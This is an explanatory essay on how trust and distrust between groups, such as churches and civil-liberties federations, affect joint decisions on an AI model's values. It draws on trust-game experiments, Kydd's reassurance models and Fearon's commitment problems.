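# Low trust between groups as a barrier to collective value decisions about technology

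## Trust, distrust and decisions about values

Societies sometimes have to decide together which values should govern a powerful technology. These decisions cover what people may use it for, who controls it and which risks are acceptable. The groups affected often doubt each other's honesty. Scholars in political science, economics, philosophy and other fields have studied trust between people and groups, and they disagree about what it is, how to measure it and how much cooperation depends on it.

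A model constitution, a written statement of the values and rules that a developer trains an AI model to follow, is one such decision. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) for its mainline, general-access Claude models, and it says that some specialized models do not fully fit the document. Several Claude models are listed as authors, and the acknowledgements thank outside reviewers. The text matters because Anthropic trains its models on it. A companion post, *Claude’s new constitution*, calls it a crucial part of training but says that the model's outputs might not always live up to it. So far developers have written these documents largely by themselves, with some experiments in public input.

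Suppose instead that a coalition of churches and a federation of secular civil-liberties organizations had to write one together, each convinced that the other wants the model to raise the next generation in its own image. Before the churches sign the draft, they have to believe that the developer will train the model on the agreed text and not on something close to it. They also have to believe that the other side means its concessions and did not put in a loose phrase like "age-appropriate" to exploit later, and that nobody will reopen the text in two years, when the balance of influence has shifted. The civil-liberties groups have to believe the same things about the developer and the churches, and neither side can check much of it on the day of signing.

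The way developers now write these documents adds to the difficulty. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic moved from rigid rules towards principles, while keeping some hard constraints such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Principles need much more interpretation than flat bans, so both groups depend on whoever interprets them.

### Trust and trustworthiness

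Trust means expecting another party to act as promised or in good faith, and accepting the risk that it will not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* points out that nobody would need to trust a party that was guaranteed to come through, and that past a certain point, the more one person monitors and constrains another, the less he trusts her. Churches that insisted on watching every training run would be relying on inspection instead of trusting the developer.

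The philosopher Russell Hardin described trust as a relation with three parts: A trusts B to do X. The churches might trust the developer to build a competent model but not to resist commercial pressure. A developer must be both able and willing to do what it is trusted to do, since a well-meaning developer that cannot control what its model learns is no safer to rely on than a cynical one.

A party is trustworthy if it would act as promised, whatever others believe about it. People sometimes trust swindlers and suspect honest strangers, so a party may be trusted more or less than it deserves. A campaign to "build trust" that raised trust without changing conduct would mostly make people easier to cheat.

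Philosophers have not settled what motive, if any, a trustworthy party needs. Hardin thought self-interest was enough, provided that the party wants to keep the relationship going and therefore counts the other's interests among its own. Annette Baier required goodwill. Katherine Hawley required only that people keep their commitments, for whatever reason. Hawley's account is probably the most useful for groups that dislike each other, since the churches need the civil-liberties federation only to keep to the text of the agreement, not to wish them well. But motives still matter in situations the text does not cover, because a party that keeps its word only out of self-interest has no reason to follow the spirit of the agreement there.

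Types of trust also differ in who trusts whom. Generalized trust is trust in most people in a society, including strangers. Intergroup trust is the trust that members of one group place in another group, such as a party, a nation or a profession. Institutional trust is trust in a body such as a government, regulator, company or scientific academy. Researchers divide trust in slightly different ways. *Three forms of trust and their association* (Newton and Zmerli, 2011), for instance, distinguishes particular social trust, general social trust and political trust. In intergroup trust, unlike trust between two people, a group's leaders can promise something that its members later refuse to deliver, so the churches may trust the other side's negotiators and still doubt the people they represent.

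People's trust in an institution is usually limited to particular tasks. TIGTech's *5 More Things to Know About Trust*, a primer from a technology governance initiative, observes that people may trust a regulator to keep products safe but not to arbitrate on ethics. The primer also describes "resigned trust", in which someone worries about data privacy but uses social media anyway. This person looks like a satisfied user to the platform, so high take-up of an AI system is weak evidence that its users accept the values in it.

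Trust is uneven when groups differ in how much they trust the same body, or when one group trusts another more than it is trusted in return. If the civil-liberties groups trust the developer and the churches don't, a promise from the developer reassures only the civil-liberties groups. When one group trusts another more than it is trusted in return, it is willing to act first while the other holds back. The philosopher Laurence Thomas described something close to this in 1990, when he wrote that Black men in America rarely enjoy the "public trust" of whites, meaning that strangers assume a person is morally decent. He described whites' lack of trust in Black men but did not measure how much Black men trusted whites.

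### Why distrust is more than missing trust

A group that has never dealt with the developer may have no view of it, which is different from distrusting it. Most philosophers who write on the subject hold that trust and distrust are contraries, like hot and cold, with a neutral state between them. In *Trust and Distrust*, D'Cruz says that he neither trusts nor distrusts his colleagues as financial planners, because he has no basis for judging them. Paul Faulkner disagrees, arguing that people who lose trust are left with distrust. D'Cruz replies that this describes what happens when trust breaks down and doesn't rule out a neutral state.

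On Hawley's account, to distrust someone is to believe that she has a commitment but not rely on her to meet it. Hawley does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be wrong, even offensive, to say that she distrusts them, because they never committed to buying it. D'Cruz thinks this account leaves something out. A financier who has bet that borrowers will default believes that they have a commitment to repay and does not rely on them to keep it, but he hardly distrusts them, since he stands to gain if they default. D'Cruz suggests that distrust also involves a defensive stance, in which the distrustful party treats the other as a threat.

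Distrust has consequences that mere uncertainty lacks. It spreads from one matter to others. Doubt about an electrician's wiring soon becomes doubt about whether he knows the limits of his skill, and doubt about someone's goodwill spreads further still. Distrust also resists correction, because a distrustful person tends to read even friendly behaviour as misleading. If another group made a concession at the drafting table, a distrustful group would look for the trap in it, while an undecided group might take it as a good sign. Distrust can also be self-fulfilling, since people who can do nothing to earn trust have less reason to be trustworthy. D’Cruz bases these claims mostly on philosophical argument and everyday cases between individuals, and how strongly they hold between large groups is an empirical question.

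Philosophers generally say that a group cannot both trust and distrust the same partner about the same matter. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) argue in the management paper *Trust and distrust* that the two can coexist within one relationship. These positions are compatible if the relationship covers many matters, as relationships between groups nearly always do. How to measure trust and distrust remains an open question, though. In *Models of interpersonal Trust*, Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006) set out the rival models. One treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, and another treats them as two dimensions that vary independently.

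Surveys give some support to the idea of a middle ground between trust and distrust. *Beyond Trust*, a preprint that draws on 13 surveys in 11 countries and on 52 focus groups, reports that between 20 and 40 per cent of the public had no coherent trust attitude, and that trust was a minority position in every country studied. It also separates distrust from "mistrust", as does *How trust, mistrust and distrust shape the governance of the COVID-19 crisis* (Jennings, Stoker and colleagues, 2021). This finer distinction looks less well founded than the one between distrusting and having no view. *Trust, mistrust and distrust*, a critical blog post, cites a study in which men's answers showed trust and distrust but no separate category of mistrust.

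### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust with a single survey question, asking people whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". The World Values Survey has included this question for decades. Across its fifth and sixth rounds, majorities chose the trusting answer in only nine of seventy-seven countries.

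Those answers are hard to interpret because one person hears "most people" and pictures the neighbours, while another pictures foreigners. Delhey, Newton and Welzel call this the radius problem in *How General Is Trust in “Most People”?* (2011), which uses data from 51 countries to estimate how wide a circle respondents have in mind. *What Do Survey Measures of Trust Actually Measure* reports Hardin's more basic objection that generalized trust is a flawed concept, because trust is always trust in someone to do something. His objection seems too strong, since people do differ in how they approach strangers, but it is a good reason not to read the national figure as a measure of trust between groups. The question names no group, so someone who thinks well of most people may still think very badly of the other party.

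Questions about institutions have a different weakness, because a respondent who answers "not much" to "how much do you trust…" might be hostile or just careful. Cook and Gronke (2004), in *The Skeptical American*, ran a national telephone survey in spring 2002 partly to find out whether such questions fail to distinguish distrust from a lack of trust. King's College London's *Measuring trust* adds that people often report low trust without behaving as if they distrusted anyone.

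Economists tried to avoid the problem by watching what people do with money. In 1995, Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game, which they called the investment game. EconPort's *Investment Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, gives the rules. Two anonymous players start with $10 each. The first decides how much to send to the second, and the experimenter triples that amount. The second player then decides how much to give back, and the game ends.

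If the first player sends $5, she has $5 left and the second player has $25, which is his own $10 plus $15. In the original experiment, players who sent $5 got back $7.17 on average, according to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*. With that return, the first player ends with $12.17 and the second with $17.83, so both gain. But the second player doesn't have to return anything. If he cares only about money, he keeps all $25, and a first player who foresees this sends nothing, which leaves both with $10.

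Real players behaved differently. Of 32 first movers, 30 sent something, and the average was $5.16. They lost about 50 cents each on average. Among the 28 second movers whose partners had sent more than $1, twelve returned a dollar or nothing, and about as many returned more than their partners had sent. Berg and her colleagues then repeated the game with new players, who first saw a summary of what the earlier pairs had done. The average amount sent rose by only 20 cents, well within chance, while the average result for senders went from a loss of 50 cents to a gain of $1.10. The evidence that second movers returned more is weak by the usual statistical standards. If the increase is real, seeing the record of earlier games increased trustworthiness more than trust.

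A player who sends money in the game may be generous and expect nothing back, so sending money does not always show trust. *Reciprocal Motives* raises this ambiguity about the original results. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, note that the average return on sending money is around zero across many experiments, so people who sent it purely for the return would repeatedly be making bad investments. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, separates the two motives by using three games. In one of the comparison games, the second player cannot send anything back, so whatever the first player gives must come from generosity. Only what she sends beyond that amount in the original game counts as trust.

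Survey answers about trust do not reliably match behavior in trust games. In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues found that answers to the standard survey questions predicted how trustworthy people were in their experiments much better than how trusting they were. Their subjects were Harvard undergraduates, according to an earlier version of the paper. Ernst Fehr and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a large sample of German households in 2003, using different survey questions. Glaeser and colleagues also found that people were less trustworthy when their partners were of a different race or nationality, which bears more directly on trust between groups than the survey questions do.

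Players in a trust game may doubt each other, but they all want more money, so they don't disagree about what is worth having. This limit of the game matters more here than the others.

### Disagreement without distrust, and distrust without disagreement

A collective value decision binds several groups and depends on what they want or think is right, not only on facts. Roughly speaking, a question is about values if people would still disagree after accepting the same evidence, as they might over whether a model should discuss assisted dying with an adult who asks about it. Whether a model's answers would help a novice make a pathogen is a question of fact, even if it is hard to test. Most real disputes involve both kinds of question. Groups have to trust whoever runs the tests to establish the facts, and because no test can settle a question of value, each group also has to trust the others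 to weigh its wishes fairly and keep to what they agree.

Groups disagree when they want different things, and they distrust each other when they doubt each other's word or motives. Disagreement and distrust are easy to confuse in practice, because a group that says "we cannot accept this clause" may dislike the clause or may fear what the other side will do with it.

Martin Luther King distrusted white moderates even though they largely shared his aims. In Meena Krishnamurthy's reading, which D'Cruz discusses, King thought the moderates had the right reasons for acting as justice required, and he did not expect ill will from them. But he was confident that they would not act on their own, because fear and inertia kept them passive.

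Groups can disagree about values without distrusting each other. In an invented case, two medical associations have worked together for decades and trust each other's word on anything. One wants an AI model to answer questions about assisted dying, and the other wants it to refuse. Neither suspects the other of a hidden motive, and a perfect guarantee that both would keep any bargain would not bring them any closer to agreeing on what the model should say. They lack a way to compromise or a vote that both would accept. In King's case, by contrast, a guarantee that the moderates would act would have removed most of the problem.

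If a dispute would continue even with a guarantee in place, distrust is not its only cause. This test is harder to apply in a long dispute, because groups that fear each other ask for stricter terms than they otherwise would, which creates a real difference in what they want. Disagreement can also create distrust, since groups that keep losing to each other on matters of value come to suspect bad faith.

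Some think distrust is the main obstacle to collective value decisions, because groups could often find terms they would all accept if they trusted each other to keep them. Others think the obstacle is real conflict over interests and values, and that groups often have good reason to distrust each other. Still others think groups can agree without trust, as long as inspection, penalties or fair procedures leave little to gain from cheating.

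## The view that distrust is the main obstacle

Groups sometimes fail to make an agreement that would benefit them all because each expects the others to cheat. The political scientist Bo Rothstein called this a social trap in *Social traps and the problem of trust* (2005). His examples include civil strife, pervasive corruption and the depletion of natural resources. People who see distrust as the main obstacle to collective value decisions think many disputes over technology are social traps too. They would say the same of the churches and the civil-liberties federation if their talks failed.

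*Trust, Social Dilemmas, & the Strategic Construction of Collective Memories* recounts Rothstein's conversation with a Russian tax official who described a social trap. Taxpayers avoided paying because they thought too few others paid for the government ever to provide what the taxes were meant for, and because they thought corrupt officials would pocket a significant part of the revenue. Rothstein also heard that there was a good deal of corruption among the more than 100,000 people in the tax bureaucracy, and that it had the same explanation. An official who refuses bribes gives up income and leaves the office about as corrupt as before.

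Economists often describe such situations as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by cheating whatever the others do. If that were true of the Russian taxpayers, more trust would not change their behaviour, because a taxpayer who was certain that everyone else paid would still evade and use the hospitals for free. Distrust can be the obstacle only if people would rather cooperate than cheat once they expect others to cooperate, which game theorists call an assurance game.

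### The trust threshold

Suppose the churches and the federation have agreed on a text for the AI model. Each side can keep the agreement by leaving the text alone, or break it by quietly lobbying the developer to interpret the vague phrases its way. The table gives the value of each outcome to one side, in arbitrary units, and the values are the same for the other side.

| | The other side keeps the agreement | The other side breaks it |
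|---|---|---|
| This side keeps the agreement | 4 | 0 |
| This side breaks it | 3 | 2 |

A side that expects the other to keep the agreement should keep it too, since 4 is better than 3. A side that expects the other to break it should break it too, since 2 is better than 0. So both keeping it and both breaking it can last once both sides expect it, although both prefer that they keep it.

Neither side knows whether the other will keep the agreement, so each has to estimate the probability *p* that it will. Keeping the agreement is worth 4*p* on average, because a side that keeps it alone gets nothing. Breaking it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Keeping it is at least as good as breaking it if 4*p* is at least *p* + 2, which means *p* must be at least 2/3, the trust threshold. A side that estimates *p* at 0.6 thinks the other will probably keep its word, but still does better on average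 by breaking the agreement, which is worth 2.6, than by keeping it, which is worth 2.4.

The threshold rises with the harm a side would suffer if the other broke the agreement. If the only side to keep the agreement ended up with −2 instead of 0, the same calculation would put the threshold at 0.8. Churches that expect a hostile model to shape their children's beliefs therefore need more trust than they would in a dispute over licence fees. Inspection can lower the threshold by making cheating less rewarding.

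Uneven trust can wreck an agreement that each side is willing to keep if the other does. Suppose the federation puts the probability that the churches are acting in good faith at 0.9, but the churches put the federation's at only 0.5. The churches expect 2 from keeping the agreement and 2.5 from breaking it, so they break it. By its own estimate, the federation would expect 3.6 from keeping it and 2.9 from breaking it. But if the federation knows how little the churches trust it, it can work out that they will protect themselves by breaking the agreement, even if they are acting in good faith. So the federation breaks it too, and each side gets 2 when it could have had 4.

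The average level of trust in this example is 0.7, just above the threshold, so a survey that reported only the average would make the agreement look safe. Making the federation certain of the churches' good faith would not help, because the churches are the ones who need reassurance. If the federation did not know about the churches' doubts, it would keep the agreement, end up with nothing and probably trust the churches less next time.

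The federation could try to keep its part of the agreement first. If the churches saw that it had, keeping their own part would be worth 4 to them and breaking it 3. But an agreement about a model's values runs for years, so neither side can finish keeping its part before the other begins. The federation can only make an early concession and hope the churches conclude that it will keep the rest of the agreement.

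### When a concession reassures

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd shows that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are. A concession then reassures the other side because an untrustworthy player would probably not have made it.

For example, suppose the churches put the probability that the federation is trustworthy at 0.5, and that a trustworthy federation would make a particular concession 80 per cent of the time and an untrustworthy one 20 per cent of the time. After seeing the concession, the churches should raise their estimate to 0.8, which is past the threshold of 2/3. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. But if the federation gives up a clause that it never cared about,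 an untrustworthy federation would have done so 80 per cent of the time too, and the churches should stay at 0.5.

Kydd modeled the security dilemma, in which states that only want to be safe arm out of fear and so frighten each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020) explain and test his model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. In the model, a benign state prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other side, as in an assurance game, while a hostile state prefers to take advantage, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows only its own type. The two states meet twice, and the stakes of the first meeting can be higher or lower than those of the second.

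If the initial stakes are very low, hostile states cooperate too, since they lose little by it and may lull the other side into a bigger mistake later, so cooperation doesn't show that a state is benign. If the initial stakes are very high, even benign states are afraid to cooperate. Somewhere in between, only benign states cooperate. Kydd argues that this middle range always exists, because both types lose equally when the other side cheats them, but only a hostile state also gives up what it could gain by cheating when it cooperates. He concludes that benign states can reassure each other however mistrustful they are at the start, as long as they begin with small enough stakes.

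This result is encouraging for people who think distrust is the main obstacle, because it implies that compatible groups can escape distrust if they choose the right sequence of concessions. Yoder and Haynes found that real people manage this much less often than the theory implies. They ran the game with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates, for small sums of money. Each player learned his own type and the probability that his partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. After the first round, the players saw what their partners had done, guessed their partners' types and played a second round for up to a dollar.

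Medium stakes worked best, as Kydd expected. When the first stakes were lowest, benign players sent fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative signals, so a signal was only weak evidence that its sender was benign. At the highest stakes they sent nearly 85 per cent of the signals, but they risked sending one less often. Even at the best level of stakes, only a little over 40 per cent of the pairs in which both players were benign cooperated in the second round. When players started with a two-thirds chance of a benign partner, the rate peaked at 54 per cent. When they started with a one-third chance, benign pairs failed to cooperate between 60 and 80 per cent of the time, even at medium stakes.

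This is good evidence that doubt alone can stop compatible people from cooperating. The players' starting level of trust was set at random, so the difference in results cannot be due to more trusting people having more in common. But the failures at high trust suggest a further problem. By the same arithmetic as before, cooperating was worthwhile for a benign player facing the second-round payoffs as long as the partner was at least about 50 per cent likely to cooperate. Many players were more pessimistic than the evidence warranted. When first-round cooperation would have been the better choice, given how the other participants behaved, benign players still refused 43 per cent of the time. Refusers guessed their partners' types correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for cooperators.

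The players were individuals with small sums at stake, and they knew the true odds of meeting a hostile partner. The churches don't know those odds for the federation. Unlike the pairs of students, people who meet the other side on behalf of a group also have to convince the members who stayed at home. *Take a chance* (Herrera and Kydd, 2022) includes this problem in a model of trust between identity groups. In the model, trust grows if some members take a chance on the other group, the other group responds well, and those members can credibly tell the rest what happened. If a church negotiator comes back impressed by the federation, her own members may only conclude that she has become too easy on it.

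Some experimental evidence supports the first two steps. Knox (2025) had Canadian undergraduates get to know each other in pairs and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some pairs played for real money with visible choices, and others played for no money with secret choices. The risky version produced more cooperation and increased trust in both same-race and mixed-race pairs. But these students had just spent time becoming closer, which hostile groups rarely do before they negotiate.

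The end of the Cold War is the best-known historical case. Kydd argues that Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, reassured the United States by doing things that an expansionist leader would not have done, such as withdrawing from Afghanistan and eastern Europe. Greiner's *The INF Treaty in Perspective* similarly credits the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles to the trust that Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan finally developed. The difficulty with both accounts is that Soviet aims may have changed at the same time as American beliefs about them. If so, the conflict ended partly because one side's aims changed, and trust followed that change.

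### How distrust feeds itself

Distrust between groups can grow when they miss the chance to reassure each other. Philosophical arguments that distrust reinforces itself mostly concern dealings between individuals, but *Distrust in the Balance* (Bijlsma-Frankema, Sitkin and Weibel, 2015) examines two groups, the judges and administrators of a reorganized court of law, who had come to distrust each other. It interprets the case using earlier research on distrust, escalating conflict, and relations between professionals and organizations, and develops a model of how distrust between groups emerges and grows.

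Their model centres on a cycle in which perceptions and behaviour amplify each other. One group's view of the other affects how it acts, and its actions confirm the other group's suspicions. In an invented example, a court's administrators introduce a form to record how long each case takes. The judges see it as an attempt to control their rulings, so they fill it in late or leave parts blank. The administrators conclude that the judges think themselves above the rules and add a second form with a deadline. To the judges, the second form seems to confirm their suspicions about the first.

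The assurance game helps explain why such a cycle is hard to stop. A group may break an agreement for gain because it is hostile or for protection because it is afraid, but the breach looks the same to the injured side. If the injured side knew that a well-meaning group would have been just as likely to break the agreement out of fear, it would have no reason to think worse of the other group. But people who believe they are harmless seldom think that others fear them, so they tend to see the breach as hostile. Their own trust then falls below the threshold for cooperation, and they break the next agreement.

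In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, a survey of models of conflict, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) distinguish public misperceptions, which eventually lead to cooperation, from private ones, which lead to conflict. If that carries over to groups like the judges and administrators, it would help to air their fears early, before either side has many grievances.

A close study of one court can show that distrust between groups can grow in this way and trace how it happened, but it can't establish how common the pattern is. The study had no comparison court that went through a similar reorganization without a breakdown, and the researchers developed their theory from the same events it explains. A reorganization may also give administrators more say over matters that judges used to decide themselves, so some of the judges' suspicion could have been justified by a real loss of power.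 The researchers also suggest ways to repair distrust, but they inferred these from their model rather than from testing them.

In his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd shows that rational, well-meaning states can fall into a spiral of hostility, but that spirals in which at least one side really is expansionist are far more likely. He interprets the origins of the Cold War as the second kind, in which the Soviet Union gave the United States good reason for suspicion. His work therefore supports the claim that distrust can block an agreement between compatible parties, but it doesn't show that this is usual. It also implies that a spiral between two groups is some evidence that their aims are incompatible.

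### Misunderstanding between China and the West

Groups with compatible aims might distrust each other only because they misunderstand what the other side wants. Writing about AI in 2020, Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone, Yang Liu, Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu argued that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings, relative to fundamental disagreements, undermine trust between cultures. They focused on Europe and North America on one side and East Asia on the other, and they called mistrust one of the biggest barriers to cooperation on AI ethics and governance.

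The most striking example offered for this view is a mistranslation. In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan for developing AI. In an English version, China was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that China had announced it would dominate the industry. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat, says the plan meant only that China would become one global centre among others, as Gabbott recounts in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*. Such mistakes persist partly because few Western researchers read Chinese, though Chinese researchers often read English.

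Many people in the West also assume that Chinese companies can collect whatever data they like, although the Chinese government reportedly banned more than 100 apps for privacy violations in 2019. Chinese observers tend to equate the West with the United States and miss the differences between American and European privacy law. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 call for respect for human privacy, dignity, freedom and rights, in much the same words as Western documents.

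These examples show that each side has misunderstood the other, but not how much of the distrust comes from those misunderstandings. A correct translation of the 2017 plan would still describe an ambitious rival. Fu's explanation is also a weak signal in Kydd's sense, because a government that wanted to dominate AI would have good reason to offer the same explanation. The shared language of the principles is a similarly weak signal. Gabbott points out that China's use of AI surveillance against minorities falls well short of the principles, so a Western negotiator might understand the Beijing text perfectly and still doubt that anyone will follow it. ÓhÉigeartaigh and his co-authors accept that deep disagreements remain, for instance over the relation between the individual and the state. They want to clear up the misunderstandings first, so that both sides can see which disagreements are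 real.

Some people also benefit from misunderstanding. ÓhÉigeartaigh told Gabbott that if there is an AI race, it is between American technology companies, and that he worries about firms using the need to stay ahead of China to justify going faster than they should. If he is right, better translations will not be enough, because some of the people who repeat the mistake do not want to correct it. Experiments can test how often groups are wrong about each other and whether correcting them helps.

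### Why decisions about values are especially exposed

The costly signals that worked in the Cold War were visible. American officials could see Soviet troops leaving Afghanistan, whatever they thought of Gorbachev's motives. In a value decision, each side largely needs to know whether the other means what it says. If the federation declares that it respects religious upbringing and only wants to protect teenagers from bad medical advice, no inspector can check whether that is true. Most concessions in such a negotiation are also changes in wording. A hostile side gives up little by making them if it expects to reinterpret the words later, so they are poor signals.

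Each side also has a reason to exaggerate. The federation may give way on a clause if churches say it violates their deepest convictions, so churches that only dislike the clause are tempted to say the same. The federation knows this and discounts such claims. Churches with a real objection of conscience are then doubted too, and may take the doubt as contempt. But in a dispute over money, the parties can agree on a sum without finding out how strongly the other side feels.

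Value decisions also need someone to convene the talks and later interpret the result. Groups may doubt this party as well as each other, as the Russian taxpayers doubted both the other taxpayers and the officials who handled the money. Together, the two doubts can prevent cooperation even when neither would alone. Suppose each side sees a 0.8 probability that the other will keep the agreement and a 0.8 probability that the developer will apply the text fairly. If these are independent, and an unfair developer would do as much damage as a cheating partner, the probability that the agreement holds is 0.64. That is below the threshold of 2/3, so both sides hold back.

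Rothstein (2000) argues in *Trust, Social Dilemmas and Collective Memories* that institutions can also overcome distrust. Trust can come "from above", he argues, because efficient and trustworthy institutions create it between people. A tax office that collects from everyone and does not steal gives each taxpayer a reason to expect that the others will pay. This probably works best where the institution already has a long record. The churches and the federation, still distrusting each other, would have to agree on an interpreter for a kind of document that hardly existed a few years ago.

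### What would count against this view

The view would be hard to defend if groups that trust each other failed to agree on values about as often as groups that don't. The disagreement between the two medical associations over assisted dying would then be typical. The same would be true if distrustful groups regularly made and kept agreements without becoming less distrustful, since that would mean distrust was not the main obstacle.

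A third kind of evidence concerns whether the distrust is justified. If groups that feared betrayal usually turned out to be right, because the other side exploited loose wording or abandoned its promises when its power grew, then raising trust would only lead more people into bad agreements. Abandoning promises as power grows is a commitment problem, and it can arise even if a side is entirely sincere when it signs. Someone could test whether the distrust was justified by comparing what each side feared in old agreements with what the other side later did.

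Reports of low trust between groups that failed to agree are less informative. The judges and administrators would also have reported low trust, but by then their quarrel had caused some of it. To show that distrust prevented an agreement, researchers need to measure it before the negotiations begin, or change it while keeping the terms on offer the same.

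## The view that real conflict is the obstacle and distrust is often deserved

People who think real conflict is the obstacle see distrust mostly as a symptom. They think groups fail to agree because their aims are incompatible, or because one group has good reason to expect the other to break its word. If this view is right, persuading the churches to trust the civil-liberties federation would not settle their quarrel, and it could leave the churches worse off.

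### Groups that want different things

People who use the same words, like the drafters of the Beijing and Western AI principles, can still disagree, and they may find this out only when they ask each other what the words mean. In *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) put that question to 14 experts from ten countries: Bangladesh, France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, the United States and Zambia. The researchers looked for AI experts who also knew a particular culture well. Of the 62 they identified, 17 agreed to take part and 14 completed an interview.

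In video calls of 45 to 60 minutes, the interviewers asked each expert to define five terms common in AI ethics guidelines (bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy) from the standpoint of their own culture. They then asked about the risks and opportunities of AI and how people should govern it.

The experts gave the values in the guidelines different meanings rather than rejecting them. They described privacy as something that families and communities share, and one complained that privacy laws recognize only the individual. To them, fairness meant access and representation more than equal outcomes. Another expert said that outsiders who moderate online content bring their own rules about nudity, although local attitudes and even local laws differ.

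Oguine and colleagues group the obstacles the experts saw to better governance into three barriers. Global ethical frameworks rest on cultural assumptions that do not fit local values. Laws and institutions fix a narrow interpretation of those values and leave little room to adapt it. Unequal access to money, knowledge and infrastructure affects who can take part. Distrust is not among the three, and it comes up in the interviews mainly as a result of other problems. For example, farmers became uncomfortable sharing their data because nobody could explain how an AI tool predicted whether it would rain.

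This supports the view that distrust is a symptom, but only weakly. The interviewers asked the experts to describe cultural differences and did not ask what keeps groups from agreeing. The researchers say that the 14 experts do not represent their cultures. Two of the three barriers concern power and resources, so the conflict the experts described was at least as much about who decides as about what is right.

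Different readings of a value need not conflict, either. One country can protect the privacy of families and another the privacy of individuals. The two readings conflict when a single rule has to cover both. Suppose a woman wants to give an AI company recordings of her grandmother's stories, and the rest of the family objects. Either her consent is enough or it isn't. Even if the two sides understood each other's idea of privacy perfectly, that would only make their disagreement clearer to them.

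Even so, wanting incompatible things does not fully explain why groups fail to settle. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argues that because war is costly, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. The same is true of lawsuits, boycotts and long political campaigns. Fearon considers whether some issues, possibly including abortion, cannot be divided, but he does not find this explanation wholly convincing because opponents can usually trade one issue against another, compensate the loser or take turns. He suspects that when an issue seems indivisible, the cause is often politics within each side. For example, a church leader might personally accept a model that refers questions about assisted dying to a doctor, but lose her post if she signed an agreement accepting it.

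Fearon was writing about states, and moral disputes may be harder to settle than his argument suggests. Churches offered money to drop an objection of conscience would probably be insulted. But if some compromise is usually better than an endless fight, there must be a further reason why groups do not reach one.

### Promises that a stronger side will not keep

One such reason is a commitment problem, in which a side cannot bind itself to keep a promise once its power or interests have changed. Suppose a new technology will shift power towards A, and A and B will then divide a prize worth 100, such as control over how people may use the technology. Either side can start a conflict before or after the shift. The winner takes the whole prize, and each side loses 10 by fighting.

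| | Conflict now | Conflict after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance of winning | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| What A expects | 40 | 70 |
| What B expects | 40 | 10 |

If they fight now, B has an even chance of winning 100 and loses 10 by fighting, so it expects 40. After the shift, A can expect 70 from a fight and will not settle for less, which leaves at most 30 for B. B might have to accept as little as 10, which is all it could then expect from a fight. Both amounts are less than 40, so B does better to fight now.

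Both sides would prefer an equal split to this fight, since 50 is better than 40. A would gladly promise an equal split, and might mean it. But both sides know that once the shift has happened, A can get at least 70 by threatening to fight. So B has no reason to wait, even if it knows A's present aims exactly. Fearon stresses that in his version the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly. The declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked.

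The problem arises only if the shift in power is large compared with what the sides would lose by fighting. If the technology raised A's chance of winning to just 0.6, A would expect 50 from a later fight. A could then credibly promise B 45, because keeping the promise would leave A with 55. Larger losses from fighting also help. If fighting made each side lose 20, B would expect only 30 from fighting now, and A would later be willing to concede as much as 40.

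A can also solve the problem by giving something up before the shift. If it gave B 35, B would end up with at least 45 however hard A bargained afterwards, and A could still end up with as much as 55. In Fearon's full model, the two sides divide the prize repeatedly, so early concessions can make up for some of B's later losses. Fearon adds that a rising state may have reason to limit its new strength, because doing so may prevent an attack.

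Concessions are dangerous when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Joseph Stalin seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries went to war, though both had clearly wished to avoid it. The churches would face a similar choice if the federation asked for the right to appoint the panel that interprets the model's constitution, because conceding that right would weaken them in every later dispute.

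It is less clear how often commitment problems cause conflicts on their own. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, but at the start of the crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Fearon therefore thinks this fear made them more willing to risk a war but did not cause the war by itself. Powell (2006) warns that "commitment problem" is just a catch-all label unless a few general mechanisms explain many cases, but he finds the same basic mechanism behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power.

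The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies the argument to AI and claims that commitment problems add to a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligent AI. The same reasoning applies within a country. A developer needs the goodwill of regulators and the public today but may need much less once its systems have made it rich. A group that expects this has reason to demand a strict law now, even if it believes everything the developer's current leaders say.

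### Whether this is still distrust

One could reply that B does distrust A, since B expects A to break any promise about the division. Fearon himself describes the two sides as unable to trust each other, and he attributes this to the situation, which gives one of them an incentive to go back on its word.

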